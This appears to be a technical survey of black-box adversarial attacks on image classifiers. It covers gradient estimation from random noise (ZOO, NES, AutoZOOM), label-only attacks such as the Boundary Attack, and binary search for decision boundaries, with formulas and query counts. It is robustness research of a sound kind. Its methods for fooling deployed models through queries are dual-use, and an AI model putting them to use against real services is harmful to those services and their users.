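# Black-box attacks that estimate gradients from random and masked noise, and their use of binary search

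## What the attacker sees and what an attack costs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. For example, VGG-19, a standard network for recognising objects, may correctly label a photograph a tiger cat, then label it a bus after a small and specific change to the pixel values. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) give this example in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* and add that people often cannot see such changes.

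An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate how to change a picture to fool the model, but one who can only submit pictures and read the answers has to infer the change. Many black-box attacks do this with random noise. They add noise to the picture, check whether the model becomes less sure of the right label, repeat, and combine the results into a direction in which to change the picture. A query is one picture sent to the target model, together with the answer it returns. According to *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), the usual aim is to find a perturbation for each picture separately with as few queries as possible.

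### A classifier and a small change to its input

A classifier takes an image x, which is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and returns a score for each label. The scores are usually probabilities that add up to 1, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) requires an adversarial example x′ to be close to x under some distance measure and to receive a label from the classifier that differs from the true one. The difference between x′ and x is the perturbation.

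Most papers measure the size of a perturbation by its l2 norm or its l-infinity norm. The l2 norm is the perturbation's overall length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value. A common l-infinity limit of 0.031 lets every value in the picture change, but none by more than about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. An l2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few places. Because an l2 distance is harder to picture, *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) converts it to brightness levels by dividing it by the square root of the number of values in the image, then multiplying by 255. On the 32 × 32 colour images of CIFAR-10, a small standard test set, an l2 distance of 0.559 comes to less than 3 brightness levels per value.

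An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose in advance. Athalye and colleagues prefer targeted attacks when testing on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because some classes are so similar that confusing them, such as labelling a German shepherd as a Doberman, is a minor error. Targeted attacks are much harder. After 5,000 queries per image on ImageNet, the attack of Chen and colleagues reached a median l2 distance of 2.30 when untargeted and 38.79 when targeted. They attribute part of the gap to starting from an arbitrary image of the target class, which can leave the search stuck in a poor local minimum.

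### With the gradient in hand

A white-box attack starts from the loss, a number L that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient of L with respect to the image is a list of d slopes, one for each value in the picture, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains neural networks, delivers all d slopes together. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used them in the simplest possible way, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

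x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Every value moves by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope. For a targeted attack, L measures the loss on the chosen label, and the plus sign becomes a minus.

Their explanation of why so crude a step works also introduces the problem of dimension. If the score is linear, it is a weighted sum of the d values, with weights of average size m. The signed step changes no value by more than ε, but it pushes every term of the sum the same way, so the score moves by εmd, which grows in proportion to d. With random noise of the same size, the pushes mostly cancel and the expected change is zero. If all the weights have size m, random steps of plus or minus ε typically change the score by εm√d, which is smaller than the signed step's change by a factor of √d.

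Experiments support this, at least on small images. With ε = 0.25, FGSM gave a shallow classifier of handwritten digits an error rate of 99.9%, and a deeper network one of 89.4%. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the deeper network on FGSM examples, its error on new FGSM examples fell to 17.9%; training on random noise of plus or minus ε left it at 86.2%. Random noise rarely points in the damaging direction, but an attacker who uses it as a probe only needs it to shift the scores slightly, by an amount the attacker can read.

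FGSM is fast, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that speed was the aim and that the method does not look for the smallest perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which brings the image back inside the permitted distance from the original. Under an l-infinity limit, this means clipping every value to within ε of where it began. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several digits and small photographs and found that the final losses clustered tightly. Based on this, the paper conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. This remains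 a conjecture, but PGD became the usual white-box benchmark.

### What is left when only answers come back

An attacker without the model's parameters can still use almost all of the PGD formula. They can choose a step size, take signs and clip the result, but they don't have ∇L. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes an attacker who observes an output for each query and cannot compute the input gradient. Black-box methods differ mainly in what they use in place of ∇L, which depends on what the target returns.

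In a score-based attack, the target model returns its class probabilities or similar numbers. Adding a little noise to the image changes the score slightly, and the attacker can estimate the gradient from enough of these changes. The attacker usually starts from the original image and tries to get it misclassified while keeping the change within a fixed norm limit.

A decision-based attack gets only the predicted label. Small noise usually doesn't change this label, because the image must first cross the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the prediction flips. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, describes such an attack as starting from an image that the model already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original, and moving towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Many such attacks find the boundary by binary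 search along a line.

In the third situation, the attacker cannot query the target before the final attempt. They run a white-box attack on a surrogate model, which they have full access to, and hope that the result also fools the target. Such transfer attacks work because different networks trained for the same task often make the same mistakes. Zheng and colleagues count transfer attacks as black-box but note a survey that puts them in a separate category. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks. It kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and 64% against transfer attacks, which gives some idea of how much the true gradient helps an attacker.

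Real services often fall between the first two situations, returning scores for only the few most likely labels. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks and found one designed for this case. They built a stronger one and tested it with only the top score and a limit of 100,000 queries. An existing attack that used only the label beat it most of the time. In principle, more information from the target cannot hurt an attack, but it helps only if someone has found a good way to use it.

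### Dimension and the price of a query

ImageNet pictures commonly enter a network at 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, and the 28 × 28 greyscale digits of MNIST have 784. The gradient has one entry for each of these numbers. A white-box attacker gets all 150,528 entries from one backward pass, while a black-box attacker who tested the values one at a time would need at least that many queries before taking a step. Random noise tests all the values at once but gives a less precise answer. In the linear example above, one random direction typically has about 1/√150,528, or 1/388, of the effect of the signed step.

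Real attacks handle high-dimensional inputs far better than one theoretical bound would imply. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the average squared gradient that remains after T steps of estimated descent. The bound shrinks as T grows, but it contains the cube of the input dimension d under the same square root. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies d by 49, so with all else equal it multiplies the number of steps needed to reach the same bound by more than 100,000. With 1,000 queries, the untargeted attack of Chen and colleagues kept the average change within 4 brightness levels for 70% to 90% of CIFAR images and within 6 levels for close to half of ImageNet images. It still had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries, though it converged on MNIST with fewer. Chen and colleagues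 guess that the number of queries needed depends on the input dimension and on how smooth the decision boundary is. If so, an attacker can save queries by searching fewer dimensions, for example by using a mask to confine the noise to part of the picture.

The number of queries is a sensible measure of an attack because real services charge for queries and limit their rate (Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote), and many nearly identical images may look like fraud. Suya and colleagues mention an exception, a model that runs encrypted on the attacker's own hardware and can be queried without limit. They argue for comparing running time for transfer attacks, which do their computation locally.

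### Three measures that do not convert into one another

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) measures efficiency by the average number of queries to a successful attack. This average can mislead on its own because it leaves out failures. Suppose one attack succeeds on the 50 easiest of 100 images at 200 queries each, and another does the same but also breaks the remaining 50 at 3,000 each. The second attack is better, but its average is 1,600 queries, compared with 200 for the first. Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the decision boundary are harder in this way, needing more queries under a range of methods. They report the average and median number of queries together with the success rate, which is the share of test images for which the attack meets its size limit within its query budget.

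Success rate is uninformative for decision-based attacks without a size limit, because they start from an image the model already misclassifies and so always succeed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends reporting distortion instead of success rate for unbounded attacks. In practice this means the median distance after a fixed number of queries. The median is the distance within which half the images fall, while a success rate is the share of images that fall within a set distance, so calculating one from the other requires the whole distribution.

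Papers also measure the size of the perturbation differently. Chen and colleagues report the plain l2 length, Brendel and colleagues report the median of the squared length divided by the number of values, and Athalye and colleagues report a root-mean-square version. Brendel and colleagues give 0.0000001 for the Boundary Attack, a decision-based method, against a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, that corresponds to an l2 length of roughly 0.12. Chen and colleagues give 2.71 for the same attack and network, but they stopped it at 20,000 queries. The difference is probably mostly due to how long the attack ran, so the published figures can't be compared directly.

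Even with the units settled, the choice of measure favours some methods over others. Suya and colleagues observe that attacks that estimate gradients do better when the task is to shrink the perturbation, while attacks that try random changes and keep the helpful ones tend to do better under a fixed limit on its size, especially in l-infinity. A ranking of attacks holds only for the goal, norm, access and budget under which it was measured.

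### Two confusions of terms

"Gradient-free" has two meanings in this literature. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* uses it for any attack that works without the model's true gradient, including ZOO, SPSA and NES, which estimate a gradient from scores. Suya and colleagues use it only for attacks that do not estimate a gradient at all, which excludes those three methods. The terms "gradient estimation" and "random search" avoid this ambiguity, and both *Random Logit Scaling* and Javeri and colleagues use them to classify score-based attacks.

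*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines "gradient masking" as a property of defences for which following the gradient at a given image is little help in reaching the closest adversarial examples. White-box attacks then fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences published at one 2018 conference depended on gradient masking, and they completely broke six of the seven. One symptom is a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box one, which should not happen because the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more.

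To make masked noise, the attacker multiplies random noise by a mask, an array with one weight per pixel, so that the noise falls only in some places or falls more heavily there. The term covers a family of techniques, not a single algorithm. A paper that mentions a mask may not use masked noise. *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) describes a masked FGSM that alters only the input features with the largest gradients, a white-box method with no random noise. In *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), the mask controls how much of the image a perturbation-generating network may alter during training.

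## 2017–2018: Estimating a gradient from scores and random noise

The simplest way for a score-based attacker to estimate one component of the unavailable gradient is to change one value in the picture slightly, then divide the change in the loss by the change in that value. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) bases its attack on this idea. The name is short for "zeroth order optimization", which means optimization that uses a function's values but not its derivatives.

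### One pixel value at a time

For the i-th value in the picture, ZOO submits two copies, one with that value raised by h and one with it lowered by h, and computes

ĝᵢ = ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here eᵢ is an array with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and h is 0.0001. Apart from rounding, the error shrinks with the square of h. Each slope takes two queries, so a full gradient takes 2d. Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, accepts images of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 values, so one gradient would take 536,406 queries. An attack may need hundreds of gradients.

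ZOO therefore uses coordinate descent, which estimates only part of the gradient in each round. It picks some values at random, estimates their slopes, changes those values and picks again. The implementation handles 128 values per round, using 256 queries. ADAM, an update rule that keeps running averages of past slopes, sets the size of each change. One extra query, of the unchanged picture, also gives the curvature along each coordinate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried using the curvature in Newton's method, but ADAM was usually faster and produced smaller perturbations.

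ZOO minimizes the squared l2 length of the perturbation plus a constant c times a penalty. In a targeted attack, the penalty is the gap between the log-probability of the strongest rival label and that of the target label, and it falls to zero and stays there once the target label leads. The logarithm is important because a well-trained network often puts almost all its probability on one label, which hides small changes in the others. On small images, ZOO chooses c by binary search in up to nine rounds. This search tunes the attack and does not locate the decision boundary. Each trial value of c requires another run of the optimization. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that this took too much computation on ImageNet, so they fixed c at 10 there.

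ZOO uses the loss from a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, and it nearly matched that attack on small images. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, both methods succeeded on every image, and their perturbations had an average l2 length of 0.200 for ZOO and 0.180 for the white-box attack. ZOO's targeted attacks succeeded 96.8% of the time. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead ran the white-box attack on a surrogate model and transferred the results, 5.3% of the targeted attempts succeeded.

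ZOO needed a very large number of queries to attack large images. For ImageNet, it optimized a small noise image and enlarged it to full size. In untargeted attacks limited to 1,500 rounds, which allows 384,000 queries per picture, it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 pictures. In one targeted attack chosen to be hard, getting a bagel classified as a grand piano, it first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. That run chose pixels more often from regions where the perturbation had already grown. Without this preference, the attack took 17,403 rounds, an early sign that an attacker gains by concentrating the search, which is also the purpose of a mask.

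### Noise on every value at once

The alternative is to change all d values in one query. The attacker draws a noise image u, each entry an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They multiply it by a small number σ, the smoothing size, add it to the picture and read the new loss. If the loss rose, u points at least partly uphill; if it fell, the opposite direction does. The attacker multiplies u by the change in loss divided by σ, repeats this with fresh noise, and averages the results:

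ĝ = (1/n) · Σ [ (L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x)) / σ ] · uᵢ

This is the one-sided estimator. With n noise directions, it needs n + 1 queries, because all n comparisons share the same L(x). Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) report in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that both score-based and decision-based attacks widely use its single-direction form.

Suppose a picture has only two values, and the loss has slopes 3 and 1. The noise (1, 1) raises the loss by 4σ, so it contributes (4, 4). The noise (1, −1) raises the loss by 2σ, so it contributes (2, −2). Their average is (3, 1), the true gradient. The average is exact because the two noise patterns are at right angles and there are as many patterns as values. With real noise neither condition holds, but the estimate is still correct on average. Each entry of ĝ contains its own slope times the square of a random number, which averages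 to 1, plus every other slope times the product of two independent random numbers, which averages to 0.

The paired estimator tries each noise image in both directions:

ĝ = (1/2n) · Σ [ (L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)) / σ ] · uᵢ

The two-sided form uses 2n queries. If the loss curves upwards, both noisy pictures have a higher loss than a straight line would predict, and subtracting one loss from the other cancels this excess. In the one-sided form, the excess remains as an error.

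Some papers write the estimator without subtraction, multiplying u by L(x + σu)/σ. This has the same average but is almost useless in practice. With a loss of 1 and a σ of 0.001, every entry of every term carries random noise of size 1,000, which hides the slope. Subtracting L(x), or pairing each u with −u, removes this noise.

### The link to evolution strategies

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) arrives at the paired estimator differently, starting from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods for optimizing a function without derivatives. The first version, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017), already used NES instead of computing a separate difference for each component of the gradient.

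NES improves a probability distribution over candidate pictures, called the search distribution, where an ordinary method would improve one picture. It adjusts the distribution's parameters ψ so that pictures drawn from it do better on average. This seems to require the classifier's gradient, but as *AdvFlow* (2020) explains, the "log-likelihood trick" avoids it:

∇ψ E[ L(x′) ] = E[ L(x′) · ∇ψ log p(x′ | ψ) ]

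The derivative on the right is of the search distribution p, which the attacker chose and can differentiate, so the attacker needs only values of L from the classifier. If p is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ centred on the current picture x, the derivative of log p with respect to x is u/σ. The right-hand side then becomes the average of L(x + σu) · u/σ, which is the estimator without subtraction. Ilyas and colleagues draw the noise in plus and minus pairs, which gives the paired form. They note that this amounts to finite differences along random directions instead of the pixel axes.

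Full NES, as described in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), follows the "natural" gradient, which corrects the ordinary gradient so that the update doesn't depend on how the search distribution is parameterized. The correction uses the distribution's Fisher information matrix. In the attack, σ stays fixed and only the centre moves, so this matrix is the identity divided by σ², and the natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a constant. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, nevertheless treat the NES attack as separate from their own random-direction method because of its "natural evolutionary step". Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, describe it as essentially random-vector gradient estimation, which the formulas confirm.

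The attack is PGD with ĝ in place of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues tested it on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a randomly chosen target label and an l-infinity limit of 0.05. They set σ to 0.001 and used 50 noisy pictures (25 plus-and-minus pairs) for each estimate. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the pictures with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps of 50 queries each.

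A variant works when the model returns only the top label and its score. It starts from an image of the target class and alternates between moving it closer to the original image and raising the target class's score. This succeeded 93.6% of the time, but the median number of queries rose to 49,624. The same paper also describes a label-only version, which is a decision-based attack.

### How large the noise should be

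The smoothing size σ has to suit both the shape of the loss and the precision of the answers. If σ is too large, the noisy pictures lie so far from x that the change in loss no longer reflects the slope at x. The estimator then follows the gradient of a blurred loss, the average of L over the noisy pictures, which can point in a different direction from the gradient at x, especially where the loss bends sharply. In tests on ImageNet under an l-infinity limit, Qin and colleagues found that raising the noise size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of the NES attack from 5.1% to 22.8%. Noise of size 0.05 typically moves a pixel value as far as the whole perturbation could in the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues.

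If σ is too small, rounding errors can distort the estimate, because the estimator divides the difference between two answers, including any rounding error, by σ. If a model returns its loss to three decimal places, each answer may be off by 0.0005. With σ = 0.001, that alone can shift the measured slope along u by 0.5 or more. Rounding can also remove noise from the input. The brightness levels of an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart on the 0-to-1 scale. If the original sits exactly on these levels and the attacker saves the noisy copy as such a file, noise with σ = 0.001 moves only about one value in 20 to a different level.

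Chen, Zhang and colleagues had a related problem on MNIST. To keep each pixel value between 0 and 1, they had written it as a smooth function of another variable. This function is almost flat near 0 and 1, and most MNIST pixels are pure black or white, so a step of 0.0001 in the new variable barely changed the picture and the estimated slopes were close to zero. They went back to changing the pixels directly and clipping them to that range.

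The range of workable probe sizes can still be wide. AutoZOOM's probe has a tiny total length of 1/d, while a Gaussian probe with σ = 0.001 has a length of about 0.5 on an Inception-v3 picture. A shift as small as AutoZOOM's shows up only in scores with many decimal places. Researchers get such scores from a network on their own machines, but a public service may not provide them.

### How close the estimate comes

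The natural measure of the quality of ĝ is the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The calculation below is original to this report. It assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the loss is linear over the distance the noise covers.

Let G be the length of the true gradient. We can rotate the coordinate axes so that the first one points along the gradient, because rotation doesn't change the distribution of Gaussian noise. Let aᵢ be the component of uᵢ along the first axis. The measured slope for uᵢ is then G·aᵢ, and the estimate is the average of G·aᵢ·uᵢ over the n directions.

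Along the first axis, the estimate equals G times the average of aᵢ². Its mean is G, and its mean square is G²(1 + 2/n). Along each of the other d − 1 axes, the estimate is G times an average of products of independent random numbers, so its mean is 0 and its mean square is G²/n. Adding the mean squares gives the expected squared length of the estimate:

G² · (1 + 2/n + (d − 1)/n) = G² · (n + d + 1)/n

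The cosine is the part along the gradient divided by the total length, so approximately

cosine ≈ √( n / (n + d + 1) )

For n = 100 and d = 150,528, the size of a standard ImageNet input, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is √(100/150,629), or about 0.026. The angle is therefore 88.5 degrees. The estimate is also about 39 times too long because almost all its length is noise, but PGD discards the length by taking signs.

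By this formula, a cosine of 0.1 takes about 1,500 directions and a cosine of 0.5 takes about 50,000. With as many directions as values (n = d), the cosine is still only 0.71, whereas testing the values one by one would give the exact gradient of a linear loss. Averaging over random noise therefore makes sense only when n is far below d.

With a linear loss, pairing also wastes queries, because the answer for the second picture of each pair follows from the first. About 100 queries give 99 one-sided directions but only 50 paired ones, so pairing lowers the cosine from 0.026 to 0.018. Pairing helps only if the loss curves enough for the cancellation to matter. For the NES attack, with 25 pairs and 268,203 values, the formula gives a cosine below 0.01.

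*Prior Convictions* (2018) proves a bound on how much the NES estimate and the least-squares estimate, the shortest vector that agrees with all the measured slopes, can differ in their overlap with the true gradient. The bound shrinks as the number of queries becomes small relative to d. The least-squares estimate has a cosine of about √(n/d) with the true gradient, which for 100 directions on ImageNet agrees with the formula above to four decimal places. Substantial improvement has to come from knowing something about the gradient in advance or searching fewer dimensions, rather than from better statistics on the same answers. A mask that keeps only some of the pixels reduces d.

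### Why a poor estimate still makes progress

If the loss is linear, a step along ĝ never lowers it, because the dot product of ĝ with the true gradient is the average of the squared slopes along the noise directions, which cannot be negative. A step in a random direction, chosen without any queries, would lower the loss half the time. When the cosine between ĝ and the true gradient is 0.026, a step along ĝ raises the loss by only 2.6% as much as a step of equal length along the true gradient.

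These small gains add up, while the errors largely cancel because each step uses fresh noise. If the gradient stayed the same, the sum of 100 estimates from 100 directions each would be as good as one estimate from 10,000 directions, with a cosine of 0.25. In a real network the gradient changes between steps, so this calculation overstates the accuracy. Momentum, which carries part of earlier estimates into the next step, makes use of the same effect.

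The source of the gain is clearer in the l-infinity case. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, where every weight has the same size m, the attacker moves each value by ε according to the sign of its estimated slope. With 100 directions, each sign has about a 51% chance of being right. On 150,528 values, that means about 76,800 correct moves and 73,700 wrong ones, and the surplus of about 3,100 correct moves raises the score by about 3,100·εm. An attacker who used the same queries to test 100 individual values would know all 100 signs for certain but raise the score by only 100·εm.

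The advantage disappears under an l2 limit. Moving every value makes the perturbation 39 times as long as moving 100 of them, and the two steps gain about the same per unit of length. In this simple model, random noise gives no better information per query than testing pixels one at a time. It lets the attacker act on weak information about every pixel at once, which helps when the limit applies to each value separately. Ilyas and colleagues write that NES estimates the gradient in far fewer queries than typical finite differences, but their success under an l-infinity limit may come as much from moving every pixel at once as from the quality of the estimates.

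Chen, Zhang and colleagues had already observed that attacks usually do not need accurate gradients, citing FGSM, which uses only the signs. The NES result is much stronger evidence, because the attack reached the chosen label for 992 of 1,000 pictures even though its gradient estimates were, by the formula, more than 89 degrees off.

### AutoZOOM and the query counts

AutoZOOM takes economy to its limit and uses a single random direction per step. Tu and colleagues draw a vector u of length 1, uniformly from all directions, and estimate the gradient as

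ĝ = b · [ (L(x + βu) − L(x)) / β ] · u

where β is the smoothing size and b is a scale factor. Because u has length 1 instead of about √d, the estimate averages to b/d times the gradient as β shrinks. Setting b = d makes it correct on average but very noisy, and a smaller b shrinks both the signal and the noise. For an average over n directions, Tu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the mean squared error and find that its main term is smallest at b = dn/(2n + d), which is close to n when n is far below d.

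At that setting, the theorem's bound on the squared error is about four times the squared length of the true gradient. Always estimating zero would give a squared error equal to that squared length, so the theorem does not show that using one random direction is better than having no information. Noise in ĝ greatly increases the squared error, but an attack only needs estimates that lean slightly and consistently in the right direction. The scale b matters little because AutoZOOM feeds the estimates to ADAM, which largely rescales them.

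AutoZOOM uses two queries per step until it finds its first adversarial example. It can then average over several directions to estimate the gradient more accurately and shrink the perturbation, though on ImageNet the benefit levelled off at four directions.

In targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet pictures, AutoZOOM needed an average of about 14,000 queries to reach a first success, compared with about 2.2 million for ZOO, a factor of 156. Both attacks optimized a small noise image of the same size and enlarged it, so the smaller search space does not explain the difference. AutoZOOM did depend on the smaller space, however, and had no success within 200,000 queries when it optimized noise at full size. Its larger steps probably explain much of the gain. With the same initial learning rate, AutoZOOM changes every value in the noise image for every two queries, while ZOO changes 128 values for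 every 256. AutoZOOM's first adversarial examples also had about three times the distortion of ZOO's, as expected from steps that spread noise over the whole picture.

The table lists the published results for targeted attacks on ImageNet with full scores.

| Attack | Tested by | Network | Norm | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Tu and colleagues | Inception-v3 | l2 | 76% | 2,226,405 (mean of successes) |
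| AutoZOOM | Tu and colleagues | Inception-v3 | l2 | 100% | 14,229 (mean of successes) |
| NES | Ilyas and colleagues | Inception-v3 | l-infinity | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| NES | Suya, Chi and colleagues | DenseNet | l-infinity | 100% | 18,797 (mean of all images) |
| AutoZOOM | Suya, Chi and colleagues | DenseNet | l-infinity | 95.4% | 42,310 (mean of all images) |

Ilyas and colleagues claim that NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. They did not compare the two attacks directly, because ZOO minimises the l2 length of the perturbation over a fixed number of rounds, while their attack stops at the first success within an l-infinity limit. A gap of this size is plausible given AutoZOOM's results with a similar estimator, but the exact factor is unknown.

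Only the last two rows compare NES with another attack under the same conditions. Suya, Chi and colleagues made the task harder by targeting the least likely label. They also clipped the images from AutoZOOM, an l2 attack, to the l-infinity limit, which may have put it at a disadvantage. AutoZOOM still did better on MNIST, where it succeeded on 91.3% of images and NES on 77.5%, with at most 4,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, NES led by 98.8% to 92.9%.

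## 2017–2019: Attacks that see only the label, and binary search along a line

Finite differences do not work if the target returns only its predicted label. Noise as small as that of the NES attack almost never changes a picture's label, so the measured differences are almost always 0, and so is the gradient estimate. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) describe the resulting loss as a step function, flat except for a jump at the decision boundary.

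Stronger noise would eventually change the label, but the picture would then be too far from the original to be useful. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at an l2 distance of 1 from a picture with 150,528 values. A typical random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary and meets it only after a distance of about 388, as far as an all-black picture is from an all-white one. Brendel and colleagues dismiss searching along a random direction because it gives perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks.

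Labels are much more informative near the decision boundary, where a small random change flips the label about half the time. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) notes that label-only attacks must therefore search only this narrow region.

### A random walk along the boundary

The Boundary Attack must start from a misclassified picture. For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel value at random and redraw until the model gives a wrong label. For a targeted attack, they start from any picture that the model assigns to the target class.

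In each round, the attacker draws Gaussian noise and scales it to a fraction δ of the current picture's distance from the original. They add the noise to the current picture and project the result back onto the sphere around the original, which keeps the distance unchanged. They then move the picture towards the original by a fraction ε of the distance. If the model still gives a wrong label (or the target label, in a targeted attack), they keep the new picture. Otherwise they return to the previous one.

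The attacker adapts the two step sizes to the shape of the boundary. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should stay on the wrong-label side. The attacker occasionally checks this share, shortening the sideways step if it is much lower than half and lengthening the step if it is 50% or more. The attacker adjusts ε, the size of the step toward the original, in a similar way. The boundary usually looks flatter as the picture approaches the original, which forces ε down, and the attack has converged when ε reaches 0.

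The sideways step is necessary because a picture right at the boundary usually regains the correct label if it moves straight towards the original. Some sideways steps lead deeper into the wrong-label region, which leaves a little room to move towards the original. The room is small because, on a picture with 150,528 values, a random step of length s typically changes the distance to a flat boundary by only about s/388.

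This helps explain why the attack needs so many queries. On ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million queries per picture before the attack converged, although far fewer were enough to make the perturbation hard to see. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack used 16,000 predictions and as many gradient computations. Chen and colleagues identify the rejected steps as one source of waste, because the attacker discards the answers to those queries.

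The Boundary Attack found small perturbations, with a median squared distance on ResNet-50 less than half that of the white-box Carlini and Wagner attack. Cheng, Le and colleagues object that this comparison used a single value of the constant c, the weight on the white-box attack's misclassification penalty. When they searched for the best c for each picture, the white-box attack reached an average l2 distance of 1.94, compared with 3.77 for the Boundary Attack. But they stopped the Boundary Attack after about 261,000 queries, roughly a fifth of what Brendel and colleagues had allowed, so their comparison probably understates how well the Boundary Attack can do.

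The Boundary Attack also works against defences that rely on gradient masking. Brendel and colleagues tested it on networks trained by defensive distillation, which pushes the output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the loss almost vanishes. FGSM failed on these networks, but the Boundary Attack succeeded. Its median squared distance rose only from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it more than doubled but remained tiny.

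### A substitute score from many labels

At about the same time, Ilyas and colleagues instead built a substitute score from labels. Their attack makes 50 copies of the current picture, changes every value in each copy by a random amount of up to 0.001, and queries the target model with each copy. If the model returns only its top label, the score depends on the share of copies that receive the target label. If the model returns a ranked list of labels, the score also depends on the target label's position in the list.

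A picture's label changes abruptly at the boundary, but the share of its noisy copies with the target label rises gradually from 0 to 1, which finite differences can measure. The measurement is coarse, because with 50 copies a share near one half has a standard error of about 0.07. Where all the copies get the same label, the share is flat and gives no gradient.

The attack then uses the random-direction estimator with this substitute in place of the real score. Each gradient estimate uses 50 noisy pictures, and each picture needs 50 queries, so one estimate takes 2,500 queries. Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on 100 pictures with the same l-infinity limit of 0.05 as their score-based attack. It succeeded on 90% of them, with a median of 2.7 million queries. That is 54 times the median of their similar attack with access to the top label's score, so the 50 queries that replace each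 score account for nearly all of the increase.

*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) reran the published code on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and got similar results. No run succeeded before 276,000 queries, and the median was 2.48 million. The paper counted an attack as successful once the l2 distance fell below 25.89, the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 0.05. Any picture within the l-infinity limit of Ilyas and colleagues also meets this l2 limit, so changing the norm did not make the task harder. In the same test, the Boundary Attack met the l2 limit on 33% of pictures within 15,000 queries.

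### Halving an interval

An attacker who has one correctly labelled picture and one misclassified picture can find a point on the boundary between them with far fewer queries. The label is correct at one end of the straight line between the two pictures and wrong at the other, so it must change somewhere along the line. The two pictures form the bracket for a binary search.

Binary search queries the midpoint of the bracket. If the midpoint still has the original label, it replaces the near end. If it has a wrong label, it replaces the far end. The two ends always have different labels, and the bracket is half as long after each query. For a line of length D, the length left after k queries is

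D / 2ᵏ

To shrink a bracket of initial length D to a tolerance τ, the attacker needs log₂(D/τ) queries, rounded up. For D = 40, ten queries reduce the bracket to 0.039 and twenty reduce it to 0.00004. The right tolerance depends on what the attack does next. The attacker normally keeps the far end of the final bracket, because they know the model misclassifies it, and this overshoots the crossing by at most the length of the bracket.

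Checking the same line in equal steps of 0.039 could take more than 1,000 queries. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) note in *Rewriting the Budget* that if the crossing is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, no search based on two-way comparisons needs fewer queries on average than binary search. Brunner and colleagues started each targeted attack from the target-class picture closest to the original and typically reached the boundary in under ten queries.

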